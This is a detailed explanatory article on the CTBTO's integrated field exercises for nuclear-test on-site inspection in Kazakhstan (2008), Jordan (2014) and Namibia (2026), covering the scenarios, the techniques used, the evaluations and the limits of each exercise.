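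In their final document, the inspectors reported no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion and left the cause of the event open. CTBTO later wrote that the most probable cause was an earthquake, which was the actual cause in the scenario. Arcania had been secretly preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake struck. The tent covered the borehole, the trailer was meant for the instruments, and a trench for cables ran between them.

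Wang called this scenario "very dubious" because the organizers had told the team to look for signs of an explosion, and the treaty does not forbid preparations for one. He added that most nuclear-armed states maintain their old test sites, so inspectors could find similar objects there even if no test was imminent. Walker replied that "red herrings" were legitimate because a real inspection area might contain nothing relevant, and the team would still have to investigate every suspicious feature.

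Walker's argument is convincing for an exercise in search and negotiation. The scenario also tested the team's restraint, since the inspectors found suspicious objects on ground full of old nuclear debris and still did not report an explosion. But Wang's objection is also valid. The exercise did not simulate an explosion, so it could not show whether the inspectors would have recognized one.

### Which results were real

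The team drove about 4,700 kilometres and flew about 2,600, according to CTBTO (2009). It spent 353 hours on inspection activities. With a limit of six hours a day over 17 days of fieldwork, this is equivalent to three or four crews working each day. Wang complained that the team had too little time for such a large area. The organizers had compressed the inspection into 23 days instead of 60.

The techniques produced very different kinds of evidence:

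| Technique | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visual observation | The team found most of the planted clues | Real search, artificial objects |
| Passive seismic monitoring | The team located small local blasts | Real signals, but no aftershocks |
| Gamma surveys | Results agreed with a survey made just before the exercise | Real background radiation |
| Soil sampling | The team practised the procedures | Invented results |
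| Argon-37 measurement | The team tried out the method | No gas from an explosion |
| Magnetic, radar and electrical surveys | The team detected effects of old tests | Real effects at known test sites |
| Xenon measurement, active seismic survey, gravity mapping, drilling | Not used | None |

The gaps had different causes. Drilling would have cost several million dollars per hole. The plan that CTBTO (2008) published just before the exercise included gravity mapping, but the team did not carry it out. The Kazakh hosts ruled out real soil sampling for safety and security reasons. Arms Control Today reports that the hosts allowed the inspectors to collect air samples but not to analyse them, while CTBTO reports that the team did analyse argon. Both reports can be true only if the restriction did not cover soil gas. The control team also had difficulty making its invented data fit the real measurements.

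The good results from magnetic mapping also need some caution. The helicopter flew 624.5 kilometres for the mapping. If the crew had covered the whole area evenly, the flight lines would have been about 1.6 kilometres apart, and a steel-lined borehole could have been several hundred metres from the nearest line. The instruments detected changes in the ground, including the groundwater, from tests more than 20 years old, but the team already knew where those tests had taken place, and finding an unknown site would have been much harder.

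The seismic network was also thinner than Wang's figure suggests. Twenty-eight stations spread over 85 percent of the area would be about 5.5 kilometres apart. CTBTO staff told member states in 2009 that a spacing of 3 to 5 kilometres was preferable and that detection became much worse beyond 6. Covering the whole area at 5-kilometre spacing would take about 40 stations. But the analysis took only four or five days, half the time that Iranian experts had expected.

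### Generators, toilets and other failures

Some of the most disruptive faults were in basic camp equipment. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the modern, computer-controlled generators and cut off the camp's electricity, while the sturdier Kazakh generators kept running. The electric toilets, which burned the waste, were unreliable. The tents, however, withstood the wind and cold so well that one of the hosts asked whether the team could leave some behind. Several states had donated instruments shortly before the exercise, so inspectors had to learn to use them in the field.

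The procedures had gaps as well. The signatory states had agreed on a 174-page test manual for the exercise, but the two sides still argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. It was also unclear what the inspectors should do with information they gathered by accident. If they had to delete all the data from a field trip because one photograph showed something sensitive, a state could use such accidents to get rid of unwelcome evidence. Some states had wanted to ban satellite navigation to protect the positions of secret sites, but this turned out to be unnecessary, as the team used it throughout without trouble.

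Other weaknesses emerged when the states discussed the exercise in August 2009, according to the US diplomatic cable that Scoop published. CTBTO staff said the people playing Arcania had not known some of the inspected state's main duties, including the logistical help it might have to provide. Germany thought the inspectors had overlooked safety inside the camp. Britain recalled that the two teams were still reviewing the final document when workers took the camp down around them.

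### What the organization and others concluded

The CTBTO judged the exercise very favourably. In *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion*, it said that it had demonstrated its capacity to launch and conduct an effective inspection, and described the exercise as further proof that states could verify the treaty. Tibor Tóth, then its executive secretary, was more careful and spoke of lessons that would bring the system closer to readiness. The CTBTO published this verdict before the main evaluation, which it planned for 2009.

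Wang went further than Tóth. He said he had full confidence in the techniques and that the team would have found relevant radioactive substances "had there been" any. His confidence in the seismic network has some support, because the network located blasts that nobody had told the team about. But the claim about radioactive substances went beyond the evidence. The team had no fresh fission products to find, did not measure xenon and received invented results for its soil samples. It would have reported the same result even if its methods had been too weak to detect a real explosion.

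People outside the CTBTO's leadership were more reserved. Johnson, writing halfway through the exercise, thought that most of the equipment had performed well but needed more testing. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the states' work on the operational manual and took part in the exercise, said that creating a credible scenario had been harder than expected. The organizers could not easily simulate a nuclear explosion, he said, and could not set off a real one. Walker thought the next challenge was to make sure that the lessons were valid and that people learned them.

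### From 900 observations to an action plan

Between October 2008 and January 2009, CTBTO staff collected and analysed almost 900 observations from the exercise, according to CTBTO (2010). The number is a poor measure of how well the inspection went, because an observation could concern anything from a missing form to a failed measurement. In May 2009, 60 experts from 16 states met near Vienna to discuss the results. They gave priority to detecting radioactive substances, the facilities for deploying a team, and field operations. About 50 of the lessons concerned the draft manual and other documents.

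In August 2009 the CTBTO presented an action plan that ran to 2013. Its five projects covered policy and operations, logistics, techniques and equipment, training, and written procedures. Under the plan, the staff would concentrate on techniques with a large effect on an inspection and on whatever had needed the most improvement in Kazakhstan. The plan also included essential matters that the exercise had not tested.

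The CTBTO had already started on some of these tasks. In July and August 2009, 38 experts went to a tunnel construction site in Finland, where controlled blasting produced real signals for the seismic equipment to detect. The CTBTO also bought a gravity meter and 20 sets of seismic equipment, and began to design a logistics system to get the right people and supplies to an inspection on time.

A separate test of noble gas methods took place in Slovakia that October. The geophysicist Charles Carrigan, who took part, wrote in the magazine CTBTO Spectrum that the Kazakhstan exercise had focused more on other techniques. In Slovakia, metal tanks worked much better than the bulky plastic bags inspectors had used in Kazakhstan, and crews saved time by processing the gas at the base instead of in the field. They also needed a vehicle-mounted drill, because a team might have to make dozens of holes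 over a large area. But this test did not include gas from an explosion either, and Carrigan concluded that parts of the method still needed development.

Data management was harder to fix. The CTBTO was designing a computer system to sort field data by sensitivity and track it through an inspection. According to the American cable, Russian experts doubted that the sorting would work. Walker feared that inspectors would struggle with the system's many forms unless they were thoroughly trained. The seismic technique was the most productive, but its equipment processed data outside the system, so its results would not automatically have been available alongside the rest.

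The plan was to raise the number of surrogate inspectors from 50 to 100. According to the cable, nearly all the new nominees lacked experience in nuclear matters or on-site inspection, so they would need much more training than practice with instruments. Tóth said that about a third of the secretariat's staff had been heavily involved in the exercise for six months, and warned that the organization would have to think hard about how to support another one without more staff. Its total budget for the following year was flat, although the share for inspections was due to rise by 23 percent.

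Most of the states that spoke supported the plan, including Britain, France, Israel and the United States, which had returned to the discussions. Brazil and South Africa were not yet ready to support it, and Iran wanted looser timing. The states compromised by treating the dates as targets. Vitaliy Shchukin, the Russian expert who chaired these talks, said that they also needed to agree on what readiness meant. They had no agreed definition when they discussed holding the next large exercise in 2013 as a major test of readiness. The CTBTO first held a series of smaller build-up exercises, and the large one took place in late 2014.

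## The 2014 exercise in Jordan

In Kazakhstan, inspectors had to learn to use some of their instruments during the inspection. Before the next large exercise, in Jordan, the CTBTO rehearsed each phase of an inspection separately. It then had to rehearse them together, and Gordon MacLeod, who managed the Jordan exercise, explained why in IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Engineers can build a car's engine, brakes and gearbox separately, he said, but they cannot be sure the car works until they test it as a whole.

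### The build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary

The first rehearsal, in April 2012, covered the launch phase. That September, more than 90 people met in Austria to practise what happens before and after the search. In seven working days they moved 65 tonnes of equipment, put up 17 tents, negotiated with the inspected state, planned field missions, wrote a findings document and took the camp down again. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) records what participants told a review meeting in Vienna that autumn.

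Malcolm Coxhead, who had led the states' work on the operational manual, played the inspected state's chief representative. He thought that minor disputes at the point of entry could easily escalate. He wanted instructions in the manual for both sides to start checking equipment as early as possible and to do other tasks in parallel. His side had also used the inspectors' polite remarks about its cooperation for political advantage, and the two sides later disagreed over how the findings document should describe that cooperation. In a real case the Executive Council would read the inspectors' account, so careless praise could help a state that had violated the treaty.

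Matjaz Prah, who led the inspection team, praised how well its experts worked together but was less happy with the heavily compressed timetable, the weak safety culture, and the distance between the working camp and the inspectors' sleeping quarters. Software assembled part of the findings document for the first time, but the players had taken no measurements or samples, so the exercise could not test how well a team reports evidence.

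The last build-up exercise, held from 26 May to 7 June 2013 on a military training ground near Veszprém in Hungary, covered the search itself. According to CTBTO's *Flexing the Verification Muscle*, nearly 150 experts from 40 countries took part, and 15 trucks brought 120 tons of equipment from Vienna. In the scenario, the fictional state of Equilibria accused its neighbour Forestia of a nuclear test. The exercise mainly tested "inspection team functionality", the organization's name for its method of turning open questions into field missions and using the results to plan the next ones. MacLeod told the Vienna meeting, when describing the plan, that the search should determine which instruments the team used. The organizers did not want a search designed to show off the equipment.

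MacLeod afterwards called the Hungarian exercise a success "in every aspect", but the changes that followed suggest that a lot still needed work. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015) lists a revised guide to the search method, a new procedure for crews leaving and returning to the base, and new mapping software. Electronic forms linked each measurement to the plan that had called for it. The field laboratory for radioactive particles, a prototype in the build-up exercises, received better shielding and detectors that no longer needed liquid nitrogen for cooling. Crews making visual observations switched from containers to backpacks.

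In June 2014, 78 people from 40 states and the secretariat attended the final training course. They had 83 procedural documents to work with, 35 of which were still drafts.

### Maridia and the evidence planted there

The Jordan exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014, beginning with preparatory work in Austria. The inspection area covered nearly 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) gives the fullest account of the exercise. Jenifer Mackby had been secretary of the treaty negotiations and attended the exercise as a technical observer.

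In the scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months. At 5:54 a.m. on 28 October, the monitoring system recorded a magnitude 4 event in the fictional state of Maridia, and it later detected xenon-133 coming from there. Maridia's neighbour Alluvia also detected xenon and requested an inspection, which the fictional Executive Council approved on 3 November. Maridia protested that the event was an earthquake in a region where three tectonic plates meet. It said the xenon came from a plant to the southwest that had been making medical isotopes from 20 to 31 October.

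A task force of experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States had worked on this scenario since November 2012. Several of them had spent many years working on nuclear testing. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who chaired the group, said it had studied 150 possible locations on maps and aerial photographs. MacLeod told a science magazine for a feature on the CTBTO that they first asked what the monitoring system would detect from a real test, and then created matching conditions on the ground.

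Jordan has never had a nuclear test, so the area contained no old craters or debris to confuse the inspectors, but it had no real traces to find either. The organizers had to produce them. Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques During the Comprehensive Test Ban*, describe the physical features, and Mackby the explosions and gas samples:

| Trace | How the organizers produced it | What this could not test |
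|---|---|---|
| The event of 28 October | They modelled the seismic data | How well analysts would locate a real event |
| Local tremors | They set off three chemical explosions | Whether a nuclear explosion leaves enough aftershocks |
| Disturbed ground | They exposed fresh surfaces and brought in foreign material | Very little, because the changes were real |
| Buried equipment | They planted borehole casings and pipes at shallow depth | Whether instruments can find a deep cavity |
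| Xenon and argon | They injected radioactive gas into some samples before the laboratory analysed them | Whether gas reaches the surface and a crew can collect it |

The organizers did not need a nuclear explosion or radioactive gas in the ground. A crew still had to choose a place, collect a sample, document it and bring it back before the laboratory could find anything in it, but the organizers decided which samples contained gas.

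They also prepared "injects", technical or procedural surprises that the control team could introduce to keep the exercise within its scenario and timetable. Mackby says only the control team knew the scenario in advance, but the people who would play Maridia must have known some of it, because in September they toured the inspection area, visited the sites of interest and heard a briefing from the scenario's writers. This was realistic, since a state that had carried out a test would know where its test site was. It also addressed a weakness of the Kazakhstan exercise, in which the people playing Arcania had not known some of their main duties.

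More than 200 experts took part. About 40 played inspectors and about 25 played Maridia, fewer than a real state would use. They worked 12 to 14 hours a day from a base in a parking lot above the Dead Sea and slept in a nearby hotel, so Prah's complaint about separate accommodation applied here too. The exercise was a much weaker test of life in a remote camp than the one in Kazakhstan.

Sources differ on the cost. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) gives an estimate of $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Mackby, writing after the exercise, says the secretariat spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money, equipment and services.

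### From 1,000 square kilometres to 29 leads

Fieldwork began on 11 November, 14 days after the supposed explosion. The organizers had shortened the initial period from a maximum of 25 days to 10. The inspectors first used satellite images and flew over the whole area in a helicopter with hand-held cameras. They then set up 18 seismic stations and sent four or five crews into the field each day to look for disturbed ground and measure radiation.

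Whenever the inspectors found something odd, such as a fresh landslide, scraped earth or a road that led nowhere, they drew a boundary around it on the map, numbered it and called it a polygon. By 20 November they had 29 polygons. The progress report of 22 November recorded 137 missions, including sampling and laboratory work, of which 35 were ground visits to the polygons.

| Date | State of the search |
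|---|---|
| 11 November | Fieldwork starts with the whole area open |
| 20 November | 29 polygons |
| 22 November | Progress report; continuation period begins |
| Next few days | The team drops or downgrades most polygons in the south |
| 26 November | Probes for soil gas arrive at polygons 18 and 29 |
| 2 December | The laboratory has found xenon in several samples from polygon 29 |
| 6 December | The two sides sign the findings document |

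Mackby does not say how many polygons the team dropped in total, or on which days. Kimball mentions a narrowing to four areas, based on a 15 November briefing by Oleg Rozhkov, the head of the CTBTO's inspection division. Rozhkov was describing the scenario, so the four may have been the places the planners expected the inspectors to reach. Four was probably not the number of leads the team had that day, because it had 29 five days later.

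The team gave up on the south partly because its crews had found nothing of interest there, and another flight and more ground visits supported this. The inspectors also received updated information from the data centre about the event's location. Because the event was fictional, this information must have come from the scenario. A real team might also receive a better location, but in Jordan it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing was due to the search and how much to the update.

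The airborne sensors did well. *Application of airborne remote sensing during IFE14* (2015) describes a Super Puma helicopter that carried gamma detectors and, for the first time in a CTBTO exercise, a multispectral camera. Its abstract reports more than 17 hours of flying, during which the camera picked out freshly exposed surfaces and material brought in from elsewhere. If all of that was inspection flying, Maridia must have agreed to at least five hours beyond the 12-hour initial overflight.

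### The door in the hillside and the quarry

By the end of the initial period the inspectors were most interested in polygons 18 and 29. At polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at an area of newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in the side of a hill. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission, they pushed a tube through the top of the door, drew out air and compressed it into a tank for analysis.

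An inspector then wiped a pipe on the hill above to collect dust, and its cap came off in his hand. Maridia's representative demanded an explanation and said the team would not return to the site if anything similar happened again. The inspector answered that the hinge had already been broken. The incident came at a bad time, because the team wanted to bring in two geoprobes the next day. These machines, which arrive on large trucks, push narrow holes up to about five metres deep for sampling soil gas. The team treated this as sampling, which, unlike drilling for radioactive debris, needs no vote of the Council. Maridia said permission would normally take three weeks, but the probes were in place on 26 November, a few days later than the team had planned.

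Such a delay would harm a real inspection, because by 26 November, 29 days after the supposed explosion, hardly any xenon-133 would have been left.

The team leader thought Maridia wanted the inspectors gone as soon as possible and decided to start on the more intrusive techniques. At polygon 18, a crew measured gravity above the locked door to look for a tunnel. It used stakes, tape and orange paint to mark out the ground in squares measuring two metres by two metres. A football pitch would contain about 1,750 of these squares, so the inspectors had to narrow the search before using this technique.

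Polygon 29 was an old quarry. Inspectors saw a pipe with wires coming out of the ground, cracked buildings and freshly ploughed land, and satellite images showed that someone had improved the road since September. As soon as Maridia noticed their interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. The geoprobe still made several holes at polygon 29. Mackby does not say whether the holes were outside the restricted area or Maridia had relented, so we can learn little from the exercise's most important samples about how a team gets past a refusal.

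The crew left tubes in the holes overnight to draw gas into a balloon, then compressed the gas for the laboratory. By 2 December, according to Charles Carrigan, the laboratory had made "several significant detections of xenon". Carrigan's gas experiments in Nevada had helped to show how xenon reaches the surface. In the exercise, he played one of the Maridians who had to explain the detections away.

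### How strong the case against Maridia was

The samples from polygon 29 contained xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37, and inspectors also found iodine-131 there. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) quotes the team leader, Gregor Malich, as saying that geophysical surveys there had found signs consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion. There was no real cavity, so these surveys could at most have detected planted objects or natural features that resembled one.

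Maridia had an explanation for each kind of evidence. It said the iodine came from a tracer spilled during a groundwater study. High argon could be natural in a limestone quarry, where the rock is rich in calcium, though background samples from similar limestone elsewhere could have tested this. The xenon was harder to explain. Maridia blamed civilian isotope production, but gas from a distant plant should have spread over a wide area, and the inspectors found it in the soil at a suspicious quarry. Samples from several other polygons would have strengthened this argument.

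Experts told Mackby that the findings pointed to an underground nuclear explosion at polygon 29. As the treaty requires, the inspectors did not draw this conclusion in their document, and Maridia still denied everything when the two sides signed it. The findings were stronger together, because Maridia could have plausibly explained away the iodine or the argon alone but needed a separate excuse for each substance found at the quarry.

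### Seismometers in the mountains

The seismic network provided much less decisive evidence. By the time of the progress report, it had recorded four local events. The team identified one as an explosion and thought at least one other might be an aftershock. The organizers had set off three chemical explosions, but Mackby does not give their dates, so it is unclear whether the inspectors missed two of them or those two took place at another time.

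The terrain caused much of the trouble. The inspection area rose from the shore of the Dead Sea, about 420 metres below sea level, to mountains of more than 1,850 metres. Specialists had tested and improved the seismic system during the build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2016), in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI*, report that Jordan's mountains caused considerable difficulties that the specialists had not expected after these exercises. Steep ground limits where a crew can safely install a station, and a valley or cliff can distort seismic waves before they reach it. Rodents also chewed through cables almost every day.

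The team also had few stations for such a large area. Eighteen stations spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres would have been about 7.5 kilometres apart, whereas CTBTO staff had called 3 to 5 kilometres preferable after the Kazakhstan exercise. The inspectors had some reason to concentrate the stations around the estimated location of the event, but if the estimate had been wrong, the event could have been in a poorly covered area.

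Each station consisted of four sensors within about 100 metres. One aim was to record tremors as weak as magnitude −2.0, because fieldwork began two weeks after the event, when most of the aftershocks would already have faded.

*The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection*, an earlier poster by Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2015), adds that precise information about the network, including each station's position and the accuracy of its clock, was crucial for locating tremors. If waves travel at five kilometres a second, a clock error of a tenth of a second changes a calculated distance by half a kilometre, which could lead an inspector to send a gas-sampling crew to the wrong side of a hill.

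### Was it "absolutely hopeless" to hide a test?

Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, said on 9 December that the exercise had shown the world that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organization. He added that the CTBTO had now mastered all parts of the verification system.

The exercise gave him some grounds for confidence. The inspectors had to find an undisclosed site in difficult country while a determined opponent argued with them. They used 15 of the 17 techniques that the organization counts in the treaty, compared with ten in Kazakhstan, and left out only drilling and resonance seismometry. They found strong evidence of the explosion in the scenario, which complements the result in Kazakhstan, where the scenario contained no explosion and the team did not report one.

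The writers of the scenario had to make the site possible to find. Hawkins said that events had to unfold in an order that would narrow the search, and he expected the exercise to show that inspectors could catch a state that broke the treaty. A real violator would try to make the search fail by choosing rock that holds gas well, removing the wires and not ploughing the field next to the test site. In the exercise, the control team could step in if the inspectors strayed too far from the plan.

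The imaginary explosion was also fairly easy to detect. At 0.5 to 2 kilotons, it was at or above the monitoring system's stated detection level of about 500 tonnes. Unlike North Korea's 2009 test, it released xenon that reached the monitoring stations. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about inspections after a smaller or better-contained explosion, which might never lead to a request for one. Because the organizers added the gas to the samples, the exercise also could not show that gas from even this explosion would have reached the surface at polygon 29 in time.

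One success also does little to justify a word like "absolutely". Even if the exercise had been a fair random trial, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Nobody would seriously expect a rate that low, but the reasons for expecting a higher one come more from the physics and from tests of individual techniques than from the outcome in Jordan.

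Rozhkov made a more defensible claim before the exercise ended, saying he expected it to prove that inspections were a viable deterrent. A state may decide against a secret test if it thinks it has a fair chance of being caught, even one well below 100 percent. It is unclear whether the exercise changed any government's estimate of that chance, but experts from several nuclear-armed states had watched the inspectors work or taken part themselves.

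### The evaluation and the plan that followed

John Walker, who had played Arcania's chief representative in 2008, led the evaluation in Jordan. According to a 2013 CTBTO brochure, an independent team would use documents, observations, interviews and questionnaires. The evaluation's main questions, drafted in 2012, were how much progress had been made since the Kazakhstan exercise, what the current level of preparedness was, what gaps remained, and how useful the exercises were for testing these things. Walker pointed out at the time that the evaluators would first have to define words such as "timely" and "effective".

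He provisionally judged the exercise successful "on its own terms" and clearly better than both the Kazakhstan exercise and the build-up exercises. This claim is much narrower than Zerbo's, because it compares the organization with its own past performance and goals and does not estimate the chance of finding a real test site.

Experts who spoke to Mackby were also positive overall but had specific complaints. Some inspectors had overlooked obvious clues. The team had underestimated travel times and had not studied its data well enough to rule out places where nobody could have carried out a nuclear test. It had taken too few samples and needed longer than expected to find the iodine-131, which has a half-life of only about eight days. A high-resolution camera and some radiation detectors failed on the first overflight, and other faults delayed later flights. The experts thought staff should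 have run the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna. The CTBTO's annual report mentions only a few problems with equipment, none of them critical to the inspection. The two accounts can both be true, because the team still reached its goal, but the camera failure would have mattered more if the site had been harder to find.

The detailed review took place in 2015. About 100 experts from 30 countries met from 12 to 16 April in Ramat-Gan, near Tel Aviv, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection workshop in Israel to evaluate IFE14* (2015). A second meeting followed in Austria in June. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) gives a total of 141 participants from 33 states for the two meetings. The participants reviewed the inspection in expert groups, and seven smaller meetings covered particular subjects. The secretariat also began to reanalyse the raw data from Jordan to find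 quicker ways of processing it, and gave the signatory states access to the data.

One of the smaller meetings, in October, looked at the software that had handled the inspectors' plans and results. The 33 experts from 14 states and the secretariat wanted it to be more stable and to make data entry easier. Peter Sankey, a British weapons scientist who had helped write the scenario, had similarly said during the exercise that the team needed to upload and process information faster.

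Other follow-up work addressed the artificial conditions of the exercise. In September 2015, a helicopter crew near Vienna tested the modified airborne sensors over visible and radioactive targets at known positions, so the readings could be checked. The United States offered to let trained surrogate inspectors visit its former test site in Nevada to see what real nuclear explosions had left behind.

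The lessons went into an action plan with 43 projects for 2016 to 2019. By the end of the plan, the CTBTO wanted 150 trained surrogate inspectors and nearly final versions of the operational manual and the equipment list. At the end of 2025, the roster was still ten inspectors short of 150, and the states were still negotiating the manual.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

The Jordan scenario later served as a test case for "data fusion", which means combining measurements from different instruments into one assessment. The 2018 paper by Burnett and colleagues dealt only with the radionuclide stations of the International Monitoring System, which measure particles and xenon separately. Analysts sort the two kinds of sample into separate sets of categories, according to how unusual each sample is. The researchers recommended linking the two sets because escaped xenon produces some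 of the particles.

If a particle reading and a xenon reading are each five times as likely after a nuclear explosion as without one, and the two are independent, then together they are 25 times as likely. But when the particles come from the same leak as the xenon, the second reading partly repeats the first, and multiplying the numbers exaggerates the evidence. A medical isotope plant could also release both. Good data fusion therefore needs a model of how the substances are related, as well as software to display them together.

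The problem is broader during an inspection, because the team must also combine records of tremors, photographs, maps and magnetic surveys. In Jordan, people did most of this work in long morning and evening meetings, and planned each day's missions two days in advance. ElGabry (2025), in *Broadening the Impact of OSI Exercises and Field Tests*, still listed combining such data in real time among the main challenges of an inspection, and called for better tools to do it.

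## The 2026 exercise in Namibia

Twelve years passed between the Jordan exercise and the next one. The CTBTO had to carry out its action plan for 2016 to 2019 and finish a third training cycle, and the signatory states did not approve a new series of exercises until June 2022. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the states wanted the series to end with an integrated field exercise in 2025. A change of host delayed that exercise by a year, to 2026.

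### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The smaller exercises in the series went ahead. Senior managers held tabletop exercises, and in 2023 three exercises in Austria covered support for field crews, environmental sampling and data flow. A 2024 build-up exercise in Hungary rehearsed the continuation period in mountainous terrain, which the seismic specialists had found difficult in Jordan. The CTBTO drew lessons from the Hungarian exercise on logistics, safety, communications and exercise design.

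In 2023, the signatory states chose Sri Lanka to host the full-scale exercise. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* says a host had to offer a large and fairly remote area with some relief, natural or artificial features worth inspecting, logistical help, and strong political support for the treaty. Preparations still seemed to be on track on 2 January 2025, when the deputy defence minister chaired a planning meeting. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence reported in *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025) that the government expected the event to bring in more than 10 million euros. In February, Sri Lanka told the other signatory states that it could not host the exercise. The CTBTO's accounts give no reason.

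In 2022 Namibia had offered to host, so the CTBTO did not have to start a new search. Its staff reviewed the offer and concluded that the proposed area, infrastructure and support were still suitable. The signatory states authorized negotiations in May 2025, and a small delegation travelled to Namibia in June. Namibia confirmed in November, and the CTBTO announced the dates on the 24th, less than eleven months before the exercise was due to begin (CTBTO, 2025).

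Planning had started well before the confirmation. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a September 2025 conference poster by Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO's inspection division, described the locations, the likely participants and the state of the equipment.

### A search area in uranium country

The exercise was scheduled to run for 42 days, from 10 October to 20 November 2026. *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (Namib Times, 2026) gives 5 October as the start, which may include time for setting up. The team was to enter through the port of Walvis Bay and work from a base in Swakopmund, further up the coast. The inspection area lay in the surrounding Erongo Region. Summers and Bramnik expected it to approach the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres, and *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports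 about 900.

The area contains desert, rocky hills and dry riverbeds. Namib Times describes it as stretching from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Valencia project and Rössing, a large open-cast uranium mine. The soil in parts of the region is naturally rich in uranium.

Of the earlier exercise sites, Semipalatinsk was full of debris from real nuclear tests and the Jordanian site had none. In Erongo the inspectors faced a different problem, because much of the radioactivity there is natural. It could hide a weak trace of fission products or lead a crew to a harmless outcrop. The decay of uranium also produces radon, so a high radon level is less useful there as a sign of gas rising from underground.

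Blasting at a working mine also complicates the seismic search, and it gives the inspected state a ready explanation for a suspicious event. It is not publicly known whether the people playing that state used this explanation.

About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians, as Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Kommersant during the exercise. The plan for Sri Lanka had been for just over 180. Summers and Bramnik give a provisional breakdown of the 250:

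| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| CTBTO secretariat | 32% |
| North America and Western Europe | 25% |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 12% |
| Africa | 10% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 9% |
| Eastern Europe | 7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% |

About 80 people come from the secretariat, equal to a quarter of its staff at the end of 2025. The 250 include external evaluators, surrogate inspectors and other national experts, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

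The stated aim was both to demonstrate and to assess what the CTBTO can do, and Oleg Rozhkov, who heads its inspection division, described the aim similarly in a statement the CTBTO published. These purposes can conflict, because a demonstration goes best when nothing breaks, but evaluators often learn most from failures. For the demonstration, the CTBTO planned to bring about 80 diplomats, officials and experts to Erongo towards the end of October, where inspectors would show them how they gather and analyse evidence.

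### How the scenario was written and how it steers the team

An outside task force wrote the scenario, as in Jordan. It consisted of experts from selected signatory states, who were instructed to make the story technically realistic, scientifically credible and consistent in its timing. The general story was mostly ready by September 2025. The writers still had to fit it to actual locations, so they planned to visit Namibia that October to choose the sites. Other experts would review the scenario before it became final.

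Summers and Bramnik describe three difficult parts of this work. The writers need several places that will prompt the inspectors to use a wide range of techniques, and they may have to alter those places. They also need a model timeline that predicts what the inspection team will do. Finally, they must prepare artificial data for each technique.

The timeline and the data depend on each other. If the scenario includes aftershocks, for example, a seismometer on one side of a hill must record them at a slightly different time from one on the other side. The control team cannot know where the inspectors will put their instruments, but if it predicts the locations well, it can prepare most of the recordings beforehand.

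Inspectors will not follow the predicted timeline exactly, so the writers also prepare injects, the planned surprises that the organizers also used in Jordan. Summers and Bramnik say that these can speed up, disturb or otherwise steer the inspectors' work. If the inspectors spent a week in the wrong valley and ignored the site with most of the planted evidence, the control team could release a new satellite image of that site. If they reached the site too early, a fictional dispute over access could delay them until the rest of the exercise had caught up.

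Nalin de Silva of Sri Lanka's Geological Survey and Mines Bureau considers injects necessary. But in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), he argues that they partly change what the team pays attention to, and that too many could leave an unbridgeable gap between an exercise and a real inspection. If the inspectors find the right site, the evaluators can therefore credit the search method only if they know which injects came before the discovery.

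The scenario in Namibia may have been more artificial than the one in Jordan, where the organizers set off three chemical explosions and added radioactive gas to samples. Namib Times reported before the exercise that it would involve no nuclear material, radiation, explosives or real explosions. If this was literally true, there were no tremors from staged explosions for the seismometers to detect, and any findings of xenon or argon from the supposed test were invented. Floyd told Kommersant only that there was no nuclear material, a term that normally means uranium, plutonium or thorium and would not exclude a small amount of radioactive xenon in a laboratory sample.

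### The techniques across the three exercises

Summers and Bramnik compare all 17 techniques in the Protocol. For Kazakhstan and Jordan they state how far the inspectors used each one. For Namibia they state only what was available, a year before the exercise began:

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Available for Namibia, as of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position finding | Full | Full | Fully |
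| Visual observation | Full, but ground method not developed | Full | Fully |
| Video | Not used | Partial | Fully |
| Still photography | Full | Full | Fully |
| Multispectral and infrared imaging | Not used | At least partial | Fully |
| Gamma measurement | Limited | Full | Fully |
| Argon-37 measurement | Demonstration only | Full or partial | Analysis off site; field equipment in development |
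| Xenon measurement | Not used | Full or partial | Fully |
| Environmental sampling and analysis | Limited | Full | Fully |
| Passive seismic monitoring | Full | Full | Fully |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Partially, without data processing |
| Active seismic surveys | Not used | Partial | Fully, with a hired source of waves |
| Magnetic mapping | Partial | At least partial | Fully, with hired equipment for flights |
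| Gravity mapping | Not used | Full | Fully |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Fully |
| Electrical measurements | Partial | Partial | Fully |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | As a concept |

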